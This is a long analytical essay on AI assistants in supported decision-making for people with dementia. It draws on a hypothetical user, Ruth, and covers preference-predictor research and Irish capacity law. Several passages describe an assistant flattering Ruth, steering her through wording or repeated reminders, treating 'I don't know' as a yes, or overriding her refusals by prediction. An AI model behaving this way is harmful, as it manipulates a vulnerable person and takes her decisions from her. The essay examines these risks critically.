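Researchers are still working out what to study about supported decision-making for people with dementia. In *Priorities for supported decision‐making with persons with dementia identified by lived experts*, Sussman, Ma and colleagues (2025) held one focus group with three people with dementia and another with eight family members. Groups this small can suggest priorities but cannot establish whether an arrangement works.

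Some components of supported decision-making have better evidence behind them. Trends in State Courts cites findings that a sense of control benefits physical and mental health and helps people resist abuse. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention* brings together studies of techniques that help people with dementia decide about their care. Helpers can offer fewer options, use short phrases and familiar words, state the question clearly, allow plenty of time and repeat information the person has forgotten. These findings give human helpers and designers something specific to try, but they don't show that a formal agreement improves anyone's life.

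Guardianship doesn't have good evidence behind it either. Kohn notes that few American states can even report accurate figures on it, and criticises advocates for comparing guardianship in practice with an ideal version of support. People could easily make the same unfair comparison with AI, by judging a tired relative on a bad day against an assistant that performs well in a demonstration.

### Software in the supporter's role

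Under American law, Ruth's assistant probably cannot be her supporter. A Texas supported decision-making agreement must be with a competent adult, and a 2017 model guardianship act, adopted by Maine and Washington, defines supported decision-making as help from "one or more persons". But the act also lists "technological assistance" among the kinds of help to consider before a court appoints a guardian, so software could in principle help Ruth stay out of guardianship without having legal status itself. The UN Committee also counts accessible information and unconventional methods of communication as support, which leaves room for technology.

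The bioethicists who wrote about Jack compare supports to prostheses. A notebook can replace some of the memory a person with dementia has lost, and unlike a human supporter, it has no beliefs to impose on its owner. Ruth's assistant is somewhere between the notebook and the human supporter. It has no preference about whether she goes to the day centre, but it chooses which facts to give her and how to word them, and its training and settings reflect what other people wanted.

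The assistant is most useful for presenting information. It can shorten the day centre's letter, read it aloud and repeat it as often as Ruth asks, which are among the techniques that help people with dementia. But its summary might omit something important to her, such as the fact that the minibus doesn't bring anyone home before four. A friend might mention this, knowing that Ruth likes to be home for her afternoon programme. Ruth can ask to hear the whole letter, but only if she suspects that something is missing.

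Helping her weigh the options is harder to do fairly. Offering fewer options is among the best-supported techniques for people with dementia, but it also makes it easy to steer her. "Would you like to go on Tuesday or Thursday?" is short and clear, but it leaves out staying at home. Wording can also steer her. "Your friends will be there" and "You'll be out for six hours" may both be true but could easily lead to different answers. The assistant also steers her if it treats "I don't know" as a yes.

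Advice can lead people to weigh a decision less themselves. *Decision-Making Support for People With Alzheimer’s Disease*, a review, describes research in healthy people in which explicit advice improved decisions about risk, especially for those with poor working memory. Most brain areas responded less when participants had expert advice, perhaps because the adviser had done the calculation for them. The research doesn't establish that this carries over to Alzheimer's disease, but if it does, the people who benefit most from good advice may also be the least likely to notice when advice is bad.

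Flattery is a particular risk with chatbots because developers train them partly on which answers people like. An assistant that calls Ruth sensible whenever she agrees to go out is steering her by rewarding that answer. One that agrees with everything she says about her new acquaintance isn't steering her, but it also isn't helping her think about him, as a good friend might by asking whether he has ever mentioned money.

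A supporter may also have to interpret what someone says or does. The assistant could notice that Ruth has refused the day centre three Tuesdays in a row and ask whether she'd prefer another day. That is still support, because she can answer. If it acted on a prediction of what she would want without asking, it would no longer be supporting her decision.

Finally, a supporter may communicate the decision. When Ruth says she isn't going and asks the assistant to tell the day centre, it has to send a message, which is level 3 with Ruth as the approver, so support can extend beyond level 2. Actions at the lower levels aren't always support. Because software can repeat a reminder indefinitely, the system could remind Ruth about the minibus every half hour on Tuesday until she gave in, then confirm the booking and stop. Each reminder would be level 1, but together they would be the pressure that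 Kohn describes.

### Acting on a suggestion with nobody in between

The need for a human to act at Levels 0 to 2 is less reassuring if that person acts on whatever the system suggests. The software discussed in Meng and colleagues' interviews included medical question-answering assistants and health apps, whose suggestions people could act on directly.

Community health centres and hospitals recruited the 45 participants, who were all at least 60 and had a clinical diagnosis. Twenty-two had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe. Everyone with mild impairment spoke for themselves, in interviews of 35 to 55 minutes.

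Meng and colleagues found that an AI's suggestion could more easily be acted on when impairment was mild. When impairment was moderate or severe, a relative or clinician more often checked the suggestion first. One caregiver said the doctor usually checked it before telling the patient whether to follow it. People with milder impairment may therefore be more exposed to a bad suggestion, although they are better able to judge it.

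The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The researchers did not count how often anyone followed a suggestion, and the two remarks they quote on the point both come from caregivers describing people who had somebody to check for them. Participants also had to recall past events, which is difficult with a memory problem. But another interview illustrates the danger. A woman of 68 with mild impairment saw a message, which may have been meant to protect her, telling her not to handle something herself and to contact her family. "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway," she said.

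Ruth lives alone, so often nobody will check a suggestion before she acts on it. For her, "You could skip the tablet if it makes you dizzy" might work almost like an instruction, even though the system would count it as a level 2 proposal. How freely an assistant may make suggestions should therefore depend on what would happen if she followed them.

Withholding advice altogether isn't a good solution. A man of 65 complained to Meng and colleagues that his software always told him to ask a doctor when he only wanted a general idea. When a man of 72 couldn't find his medicine, his software helped without giving him an answer to follow. It asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered. But a man of 60 found the constant questions so tiring that he wanted to stop using his app.

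### When AI help still counts as support

Ruth has to choose the help herself. Her son picked her system, so it doesn't yet meet this condition, even if he meant well. He could fix this by going through the system with her one area at a time, as Jack did with his friends, though it would be better if someone with less at stake did it. She might want the tablet reminders but refuse the call screening. Somebody should also ask her from time to time whether her choices have changed.

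She must also be able to refuse support. The UN Committee holds that a person may refuse, change or end it at any time. She should be able to stop a voice assistant by saying "stop", without entering a password or calling her son for permission. If she refuses one kind of help, she should still get the others.

Nobody who shapes the assistant's advice should profit from Ruth's answer. A vendor that earns a commission on repeat prescriptions has a reason to make reordering the default, and one that profits from long conversations has a reason to keep her talking. Her son also has an interest, because he has less to worry about at work when she is at the day centre. Telling Ruth about these interests is not enough. A 69-year-old man in the study by Meng and colleagues knew his software was recording him but didn't understand what that meant, and it only made him uneasy. It would be better to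 remove the commission and have someone independent check how the assistant words its questions, in keeping with the regular review that Article 12 requires.

The final decision has to stay with Ruth, including the right to change her mind the next day. Some laws let a human helper refuse to go along with a harmful decision, as Ireland's does in cases of foreseeable serious harm, but an assistant that did this would be overriding her and would need a justification other than support. Ruth could also lose control of her decisions without being overridden. A man of 70 told Meng and colleagues that his software once asked him to show its advice to his daughter and not decide by himself. He handed her the phone, she read it, and then "she told me what to do". An assistant that kept sending Ruth to her son could similarly leave him making her decisions, without ever going above level 2.

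## Substituted judgment, and whether an AI can predict what a person would want

When a person can't make a decision even with good support, someone else has to decide. Substituted judgment is the standard of deciding as the person would have decided if able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) explains that this standard combines a prediction about what the person would choose in the present circumstances if they had the capacity with a norm that others should follow that choice.

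An AI system could help only to predict what Ruth would want. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't show that anyone should act on it, especially when Ruth is present and saying she wants something else.

### Quinlan and Saikewicz

American courts developed the substituted judgment standard for medical treatment in two cases in the 1970s. Karen Ann Quinlan was 21 when she stopped breathing in 1975 and suffered severe brain damage. Her doctors kept her on a ventilator, and her father asked the courts to make him her guardian so he could have it withdrawn. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court reasoned that Quinlan could have refused the ventilator herself if she had become lucid for a moment and understood her condition. Since she couldn't, the court allowed her guardian and family to use their best judgment about whether she would have refused, provided that her doctors and a hospital ethics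 committee agreed she had no reasonable prospect of recovery. She had once told friends that she wouldn't want to be kept alive in such a state, but the court gave these remarks little weight.

Quinlan had had 21 years to form opinions, but Joseph Saikewicz, who was 67 and had a profound intellectual disability, had never been able to make a decision about medical treatment. He had lived in state institutions for most of his life when he developed leukaemia in 1976. Chemotherapy offered a 30% to 50% chance of remission, probably for between two and 13 months. It would also have made him ill, and he couldn't have understood why people were holding him down to give it. A judge allowed his doctors to withhold it, and he died that September.

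In 1977, the highest court in Massachusetts explained why it had upheld the decision to withhold chemotherapy from Saikewicz. It accepted that most people with his illness would choose the treatment. But it asked what Saikewicz himself would choose if he were competent, taking into account that he was not competent and never would be.

A competent Saikewicz is a very strange person to imagine. He would have had different experiences and probably different values, and the real Saikewicz had left no earlier views from which to predict anything. In a case like his, there is no fact about what the person would want that could make a prediction right or wrong. The considerations that decided the case, such as his pain, his fear and the short remission, concerned what the treatment would do to him. The court therefore seems to have judged his best interests, although it called this substituted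 judgment. It had a good reason for its wording, since it wanted Saikewicz to have the same right to refuse treatment as anyone else. It later applied the same standard to antipsychotic drugs in the Rogers ruling.

### How best interests differs

Under the best-interests standard, someone else chooses what is best for the person and treats the person's wishes as one consideration. Suppose in a few years Ruth can no longer say whether she wants to go to the day centre. Her son would apply substituted judgment by asking whether she would have gone, given that she never liked organised fun. Under best interests, he would ask whether the company and a hot lunch would do her good. He might reach the same answer both ways, because doing what someone likes is usually good for them.

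Medical ethics commonly ranks the standards. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes an order that begins with what the patient said in advance about the treatment. If the patient said nothing, the decision should follow the preference that their values and past choices suggest. Best interests applies when the patient was never competent or nobody knows anything about their values, which is where Saikewicz would belong. The law in England and Wales instead uses best interests throughout and requires decision-makers to consider the person's past and present wishes. The UN Committee rejects best interests for adults.

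### How well relatives predict

One way to predict Ruth's choices is to ask her son. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices. A surrogate is anyone who makes medical decisions for a patient, whether the patient chose them or they are the next of kin.

Unconscious patients can't say what they want, so the studies used hypothetical scenarios. In one, the patient had been in a coma for months after a stroke and couldn't breathe without a machine. Patients said which treatments they would want, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The review covered 16 studies, 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers, according to Shalowitz and colleagues' follow-up paper, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients,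 and Why?* (2007). Surrogates were right 68% of the time.

*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* reports that the review found no significant improvement in surrogates' accuracy when people chose their own surrogate or talked with them beforehand. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which such talks only made surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know. If that is right, a conversation with Ruth could make her son more confident without making his predictions more accurate.

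Surrogates may make some of these errors because they apply the best-interests standard instead of substituted judgment. In one study of mostly white, educated American women, 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. Another review found that surrogates did better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment. Patients also change their minds, so a surrogate who correctly remembers what someone wanted last year may be wrong about what they want now. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways.

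These results are weak evidence of how well Ruth's son would predict her ordinary choices, because more than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. He may have a much better idea of whether his mother likes to be home by four than of whether she would want a ventilator, but he mostly hears about her days by phone, so he may not.

### Predicting from other people's answers

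The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to improve on these guesses. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public about which treatments they would want in various situations, and record details such as age, gender and religion. A statistical model would then find how these details relate to the answers. When a patient could no longer decide, a clinician would enter the patient's details and receive the probability that the patient would want a given treatment. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a woman of 65 with late-stage cancer and a chest infection. The predictor would use the answers of thousands of similar people to estimate whether she would want intensive care.

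Rid and Wendler considered three uses for the prediction. It could inform the discussion between family and clinicians, or settle the decision unless a surrogate objected. In the strongest version, clinicians would follow it unless they had a compelling reason to think it conflicted with the patient's values. Others have gone further and proposed that an algorithm make the decision when a patient has no legally authorised surrogate. That would affect people who live alone most.

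*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9% of whom would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide. But Refolo and colleagues found more arguments against predictors than for them in the 16 publications they reviewed. A common objection is that a prediction based on other people doesn't respect the patient as an individual, even if it's right. Most women of 81 might enjoy the day centre, for example, but Ruth wouldn't consider that her own reason for going.

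### Predicting from the person's own records

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version called the P4 to meet this objection. Developers would start with a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, which learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. They would then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of text by or about one person, which could include emails, social media posts, medical records, recorded conversations with doctors and answers to questions about treatment. They could give the medical material more influence by training the model on it more times.

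Earp and colleagues want a model that families and clinicians could question to predict which treatment the patient would prefer, how strongly, and how the patient would want others to decide. They imagine a woman of 26 in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about tube feeding. A model based on population data might predict that she would refuse it, because most young women like her would. A model tuned on her own writing might indicate that she would want it to continue.

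### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that this second model cannot do what its inventors hope. If a patient's records contain evidence of what the patient would want, the family can read it and doesn't need the model. If the records contain no such evidence, the model will still produce an answer, but from patterns in the general text on which it first trained. It would then be a population predictor again, except that it might write in the patient's style.

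Marchegiani describes the case of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she couldn't imagine anything worse than paralysis, brain damage and life on a machine. A tuned model might correctly predict that she wouldn't want life support, but tuning removes the context that she wrote this recently, seriously and to someone she trusted. In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant, yet the model predicts that she wants to live, and nobody reading the answer could tell that it had no basis in her life.

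In the third version, which Marchegiani thinks is the most realistic, the evidence conflicts. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that considered withdrawing life support a sin, and she often repeated this view. Recently she had begun to doubt it, but she told only a friend because she feared what her family would think. The model would probably reproduce the older view because it appears more often.

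Marchegiani would rather have software that searches the records and shows what the person wrote, with the date, the recipient and a link to the original. It would list statements on both sides and leave the family and clinicians to weigh them. This poses a serious privacy risk, because a search for Alice's views on life support might turn up an affair. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first.

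Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues defended the P4 in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a month before Marchegiani's paper appeared. They were answering earlier critics, but some of their replies also apply to the dilemma. They regard the model's tendency to fall back on its general training as a technical problem, because developers can adjust how much weight the personal material gets. They also expect the model to give reasons that people can check, such as an email in which a man said he would never want to live in the condition of a friend's father.

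That example supports Marchegiani's argument more than theirs. A search can find the email if it exists, and the family would need that search anyway to find out whether the model made it up.

Earp and colleagues make a stronger case when they compare the P4 with what patients have now. Some patients have no relative to ask, and relatives who are asked often guess wrong while in great distress. Funer and Hempeler would put more effort into helping people write advance directives, documents that record their wishes about future treatment. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigning have persuaded too few people to write one. They also cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

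The dilemma also leaves out an important middle case. A person's records may contain no statement about the decision but hundreds of small clues, such as a habit of turning down help or of ringing the same friend when upset. No single clue would settle the decision, but someone who knew the person well could learn a lot from all of them together. A model might too, but Earp and colleagues agree that the only way to find out is to build one and test it.

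### What the tests have measured

No one appears to have published a test of whether a language model tuned on a person's own records can predict that person's treatment choices. Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested their prototype by April 2026. Several experiments have tested something similar.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) tested the population version directly, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model was trained on demographic details, another on information likely to be in medical records, and a third on richer information about individual preferences. All three did better than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%. This is good evidence that a program can match or beat a relative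 on one yes-or-no question. It isn't evidence of great insight, because a program that always answered yes would be right 70% of the time if 70% of the population wanted resuscitation.

Language models have produced mixed results. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people in Singapore to train an agent to speak for them about resuscitation. The five scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. Participants and their agents agreed 86.7% of the time. But the group was small and well educated, with an average age of 53. Participants had also only just told the agents their preferences, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would still be right years later, after the person had developed dementia.

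Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 examples of choices between two cancer treatments and asked it to predict new ones. GPT-4 was right about 70% of the time after 28 examples. In a separate test, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten and then levelled off. The 50 "patients" were synthetic and generated from real people's answers. In a later conference abstract, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, the same group describes such results as predictions of average choices and says it remains unclear whether the models can capture differences between individuals.

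Another experiment suggests that language models may struggle to predict what a person would want. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports how well models predicted individual people's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. Showing a model 20 of a person's earlier decisions brought little or no consistent improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time when people had to pick a patient, and 76% when they could also be undecided, so the language models failed to use information that the examples contained.

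Earp and colleagues rely more on an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who used long interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. The simulations scored about 85% on a large social survey, and Earp and colleagues suggest that similar accuracy about treatment would easily beat most surrogates. But the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If they repeated 80% of them, a score of 85% would mean matching only 68% of the original answers, the same accuracy as the surrogates in the 2006 review. Marchegiani adds that these simulations could use the interview text when generating answers, whereas a tuned model would have to rely on what it had learned from years of records.

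### Earlier values or present wishes

Dementia can change what people enjoy and care about, and philosophers disagree about whether their earlier values should still govern decisions made for them. Better predictions wouldn't settle whether an AI should predict what the person would have wanted before dementia or what they want now.

Ronald Dworkin defended the earlier values in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished experiential interests, which concern having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole, such as raising one's children well or keeping a religious commitment. His example was Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student used to visit. She was remarkably cheerful and enjoyed reading mysteries, although her place in the book seemed to jump about at random.

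Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier asking not to be treated for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He argued that others should follow it even though she now seemed happy. In his view, autonomy is the right to shape one's whole life according to one's own values, and Margo could judge her life as a whole when she signed the document but could no longer do so.

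Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people don't live by a grand design but take life as it comes, and would be happy to take dementia the same way. People who sign such documents may also know very little about living with dementia, and they can't change their minds in the light of experience. Dresser also questioned whether someone whose memory and personality have changed so much is still the same person in the sense that would give her earlier self authority over her. Above all, following the document would mean that the present Margo, who enjoys her life, would die of a treatable illness.

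Dworkin seems right that people can care about more than their future comfort. Many people would be upset to learn that they will one day abandon a faith or a friend, even if they will be content when it happens. Dresser has the stronger argument about evidence, because a healthy person's guess about life with dementia is a poor basis for denying treatment to someone who enjoys that life. Agnieszka Jaworska took a middle position in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), arguing that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, and not merely want them, long after they lose a clear view of their whole lives. On this account, a present wish can deserve respect as an exercise of autonomy as well as for the pleasure of having it fulfilled.

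Ruth is at an early stage, so the dispute hasn't yet arisen for most of her decisions, but it could later. Suppose she stopped speaking to her brother 30 years ago over something she considered unforgivable, and in a few years she starts asking to ring him every afternoon. Someone who agreed with Dworkin might worry that the calls betray something she stood for, while someone who agreed with Dresser would point out that she looks forward to them.

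A predictor tuned on Ruth's letters would probably predict that she wouldn't want the calls, because most of the letters date from the quarrel. Its developers would have sided with Dworkin simply by choosing the training data. Earp and colleagues make that choice deliberately, since they want to predict the preferences that patients held when last autonomous. They also aim to capture the patient's deeper values rather than every choice the patient would actually have made, because a fear of needles, for instance, shouldn't rule out a drip. That makes sense for someone who is unconscious, but it would be dangerous in Ruth's home, because software could dismiss almost any refusal as a passing mood that conflicts with her deeper values.

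### Predictions in Ruth's ordinary day

Daily routines are better suited to prediction than end-of-life decisions. Ruth might decide 20 small things a day, such as when to have lunch, which radio station to listen to and whom to ring back. Her system could record 600 such choices in a month, whereas most people never face a decision about a ventilator. It can also check its predictions by asking her.

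The records can still mislead. Ruth's son entered many of her appointments, so the calendar partly reflects what he wanted. The assistant's predictions can also skew the log. If it puts on the same station every morning and Ruth doesn't object, the log will soon show a strong preference for that station. Wilkinson and colleagues raise a similar worry about self-reinforcing preferences when discussing predictions for children. The system should therefore record who made each choice, and shouldn't learn from its own choices. Details missing from the log may also matter. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises medical models for ignoring setting, timing and relationships, and Ruth's interest in the day centre may depend on how she slept or who else will be there.

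Marchegiani's search tool could be adapted for smaller questions. The assistant could remind Ruth that in March she said she liked to be home by four, instead of telling her that she would want to be. She can then reply that she no longer minds being out later.

A prediction is most useful when Ruth hasn't said what she wants. Suppose the day centre needs to know by noon whether she wants soup or a sandwich on Tuesday, and she is asleep. If she has agreed to this kind of help, the assistant can order the soup she usually has and tell her when she wakes. The choice matters little, and she can change it when she gets there.

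Suppose Ruth is happy to go to the day centre on nine Tuesdays out of ten. A program that always predicts she will want to go is right 90% of the time, but it is wrong every time she doesn't. When she says no, she gives the system new information. To use invented numbers, suppose she says no on 5% of the days when she would have been glad to go, perhaps because she is tired or has misheard, and on 80% of the days when she doesn't want to go. Over 1,000 Tuesdays she would refuse 125 times, and on 80 of them she would mean it. Her refusal cuts the chance that she would be glad to go from 90% to 36%, so the system should at least stop relying on its first prediction.

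Whatever the numbers turn out to be, a person's refusal is more than evidence of what she would want. Funer and Hempeler draw on an older argument by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock that a competent person's choice is an act of will, which a prediction of their preferences cannot replace. If Ruth is able to decide about the day centre, her answer settles the matter, even if the system predicts with high confidence that she would enjoy going. If she lacks the capacity to decide on a particular morning, her refusal still shows what she wants now. A human with the legal right to override it would then decide whether to do so, and might treat a prediction as one piece of evidence. An instruction that Ruth signed in advance to bind her later self would raise a separate problem, because it would be her own choice rather than a prediction.

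Even an accurate predictor would make many mistakes in a household. If it made 20 choices a day for Ruth and was right 90% of the time, it would get two wrong a day on average, or about 730 a year. Those mistakes could be acceptable or quite harmful, depending on whether anyone can notice and undo them.

Suppose the assistant puts on the wrong radio station, and Ruth has it change back within ten seconds. At three o'clock that day, it sends a friend's call to voicemail because Ruth usually naps then, but she is awake and would have loved to talk. The phone never rings and the friend leaves no message, so Ruth doesn't know about the call and can't correct the mistake. The accuracy figure counts each mistake as one error.

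Raising the accuracy to 95% would prevent one of the day's two mistakes, but not necessarily the missed call, which letting the phone ring would certainly prevent. Otherwise, the assistant could tell Ruth later that her friend had rung and offer to call back. Without a check like this, the system may count the missed call as a success because nobody complained, and its real accuracy could be well below the 90% in its log.

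## Which legal role each level resembles

Irish law grades the people who help with decisions by how much of the decision they take over, so it is a good scheme to compare with the six authority levels. If Ruth lived in Ireland and her representative ignored her wishes, someone could complain, an official could investigate and a court could replace the representative.

The scheme comes from the Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since April 2023. It replaces wardship, in which a court treated an adult as unable to decide anything. Anyone acting under the Act must give effect, as far as practicable, to the person's "past and present will and preferences". Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) sets out this duty from a recent judgment. The wording covers both sides of the argument between Dworkin and Dresser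 without ranking them, so it wouldn't settle what to do if Ruth began asking to ring the brother she cut off 30 years ago.

### Four roles in the Irish Act

Ruth could appoint a decision-making assistant if she thought her capacity was in question or soon would be. The assistant gathers and explains information, finds out what she wants, helps her express it and tries to ensure that others carry out her decision. The Law Reform Commission's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2015), a consolidated text of the law, forbids the assistant to decide for her and treats the decision as hers for all purposes. Either of them can end the agreement at any time. Supervision is light, with no yearly reports, but anyone can complain to the director of the Decision Support Service, the public body that oversees the scheme, and a court can remove the assistant.

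A co-decision-maker makes decisions jointly with the person. Ruth would have to choose a relative or friend she has come to trust through personal contact over time. Their application needs two character references, a reason an assistant wouldn't be enough, and a professional's opinion that Ruth can make the decisions with this help. Her close family and other helpers then have five weeks to object. Once the director registers the agreement, a decision within its scope is void if Ruth or the co-decision-maker makes it alone. The co-decision-maker must go along with Ruth's wishes unless serious harm is reasonably foreseeable, which limits their power to veto. They submit a yearly report that Ruth has approved, and the director reviews the agreement after about a year and then at least every three years. Either of them can revoke the agreement, though Ruth would need a professional to confirm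 that she had the capacity to do so.

A court appoints a decision-making representative for someone who can't make certain decisions even with a co-decision-maker, or who could but has nobody to take that role. The representative makes the decisions listed in the court's order, after trying to find out what the person wants. The court must give these powers no more scope and no longer duration than necessary, and it can appoint different representatives for different decisions. If no suitable relative or friend is willing, it chooses from a panel of professionals. Representatives report to the director every year, and the court can change or end the order.

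Ruth could instead choose her own decision-maker by making an enduring power of attorney while she still has capacity. She would register it with the Decision Support Service straight away. If her attorney later believed she could no longer make some of the decisions it covers, they would notify the director and enclose statements from two health professionals. Ruth and her family could object. Ruth can revoke the power until the director accepts the notification. After that, she can revoke it only by showing that she has regained capacity. Her instructions also no longer legally bind the attorney, though the attorney must still follow her wishes where practicable.

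The last two roles let someone else decide for the person, which is called substitute decision-making. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants states to abolish it, but according to The Irish Times, Ireland told the UN in August 2026 that it would keep the practice where "necessary" (*Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when 'necessary', UN told*, 2026).

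### How many people use each role

The Decision Support Service had registered 7,823 arrangements by the end of January 2026. Hayes Solicitors' guide for health professionals, *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015*, lists 5,422 enduring powers, 2,014 representation orders, 202 assistance agreements and 185 co-decision-making agreements. The Government of Ireland's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report*, from March 2026, gives consistent, rounded totals of over 7,000 arrangements, including more than 5,000 enduring powers and over 2,000 representation orders. Only 5% of the arrangements are assistance or co-decision-making agreements, under which the person takes part in every decision.

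The two assisting roles made up a larger share of arrangements at first. Figures given to the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, show that they accounted for 36 of the 421 arrangements completed by mid-April 2024, or about 9%. But most of the growth since then has come from enduring powers, which people make in advance and may never need. Excluding those, representation orders outnumbered the two assisting roles by about six to one in April 2024 and about five to one in January 2026.

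Hayes Solicitors suggest that few people know about the assisting roles, which is plausible. But the figures also leave out everyone who gets help without signing anything, so the low numbers don't show that few people get help with decisions. If Ruth's friend from church already explains her letters to her, a formal agreement may not seem worth the trouble.

There is better evidence of a shortage of co-decision-makers. The National Disability Authority's *The journey from wardship to supported decision-making* (2026) followed people leaving wardship. Of the 250 whom the courts had discharged by the end of November 2025, 195 got a representative, 22 had a co-decision-maker and 33 needed neither. In five of the 59 discharges that researchers observed, the court appointed a representative for someone who could have decided with a co-decision-maker, because no suitable person was available.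 Ireland has a panel of professional representatives but no panel of co-decision-makers, so if Ruth had no relatives or friends to ask, the state could find her a representative to decide for her but not a co-decision-maker.

Former wards are an unusual group, and many may have had severe impairments, so these proportions wouldn't hold for people with early dementia. The Act also reduces the problem a little by requiring a representative who was appointed because there was no co-decision-maker to decide jointly with the person where practicable, and by ending the appointment order if the person later registers a co-decision-making agreement.

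Software could do some of the explaining that an assistant does, but it wouldn't be the trusted friend whom the co-decision-making role requires.

### Matching the roles to the levels

An authority level matches an Irish legal role only once someone names the approver, because the roles differ in who decides and the levels differ in what the software does. If the system cancels the minibus because Ruth said yes, it is doing an assistant's work. If Ruth and a friend both have to agree, the arrangement resembles co-decision-making. If only her son's answer counts, he is acting like a representative, even if nobody has appointed him.

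Most of the safeguards below protect people under several legal roles. The table lists each one beside a level where it matters a great deal.

| Authority level | Nearest legal role | Safeguard that comes with the role | Usual equivalent in an AI product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: records | Assistant who gathers information | Duty: collect only what a decision reasonably requires and use it for nothing else | Partial: a privacy policy, which the vendor writes |
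| 1: reminds or informs | Assistant who explains information | Appointment: Ruth chooses the assistant in a signed agreement | Weak: whoever opens the account accepts the terms |
| 2: proposes | Assistant, or co-decision-maker who discusses the alternatives | Complaint: anyone can complain to an independent director | Weak: the vendor's own customer support |
| 3: acts after approval | Assistant if Ruth approves; co-decision-maker if she and a friend must both approve; representative or attorney if someone else approves for her | Register: shows who holds a role and for which decisions, except for assistants | None: a list of account users shows who can log in, not who has legal power |
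| 4: acts unless stopped | No close match; nearest is an attorney or representative acting within set powers | Removal: a court can end the role | Partial: the account holder, who may be her son, can cancel |
| 5: acts and reports afterwards | Attorney or representative | Reporting: regular reports to an outside supervisor | Partial: a log or message for the account holder |

Level 4 fits worst because the system goes ahead when nobody answers, and Irish law relies much less on silence. Ruth's family have five weeks to object to a co-decision-making agreement, but even if they don't, the director still has to check that the agreement reflects her wishes and that she understands it.

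The Act's provision for urgent cases is a good model for level 5. An attorney who has notified the director that Ruth lacks capacity may have to act before the director accepts the notification. The attorney must then report what they did, why it couldn't wait, how they encouraged her to take part, and what happened. A typical alert such as "Blocked 1 call" covers only the first of these. Adding the other three would tell Ruth much more about why she had received so few calls.

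In Meng and colleagues' study, a face scan in an app stopped a man from changing the time of a reminder. The app required a second person, as a co-decision-making agreement does, but it wrongly left out the duty such an agreement puts on that person to go along with what the man wanted.

The complaints procedure is too slow to be a good model for software. The director has three months to form a view on a complaint and can extend this by up to six more. An independent review recommended more flexible deadlines for complex cases, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Review of DSS notes digital ‘challenges’* (2026). Such deadlines may suit a dispute about a representative's conduct, but Ruth would need someone to correct a wrong dispenser setting the same day.

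Human roles can also be too broad. In October 2026 the Irish Supreme Court gave its first ruling on the Act, in the case of a young woman it called Ava. The High Court had discharged her from wardship and appointed a representative from the panel for her personal welfare, property and affairs. Her half-sister appealed, arguing partly that the order covered these wide categories without identifying individual decisions. The Supreme Court found that the High Court had misapplied the Act's principles, and it sent the appointment back for a new hearing, as Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports. Some professionals interviewed by the National Disability Authority also said that broad orders left representatives unsure where their role ended. An order for "personal welfare" has much the same weakness as a single authority level for everything Ruth's system does.

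### Whether software can hold a role

An AI system can't hold any of these roles in Ireland. An assistant and a representative must each be a person aged at least 18. A co-decision-maker must also be a relative or friend, and has to sign the agreement and give a date of birth. An attorney can be an adult or a trust corporation, which is a company that manages property for others. However, the Irish Statute Book's *Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2015), as first passed, lists assistive technology among the ways a person may communicate a decision.

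England and Wales have a similar rule. Under section 10 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an attorney must be an individual aged 18 or over, but a trust corporation can serve if the power covers only property and financial affairs.

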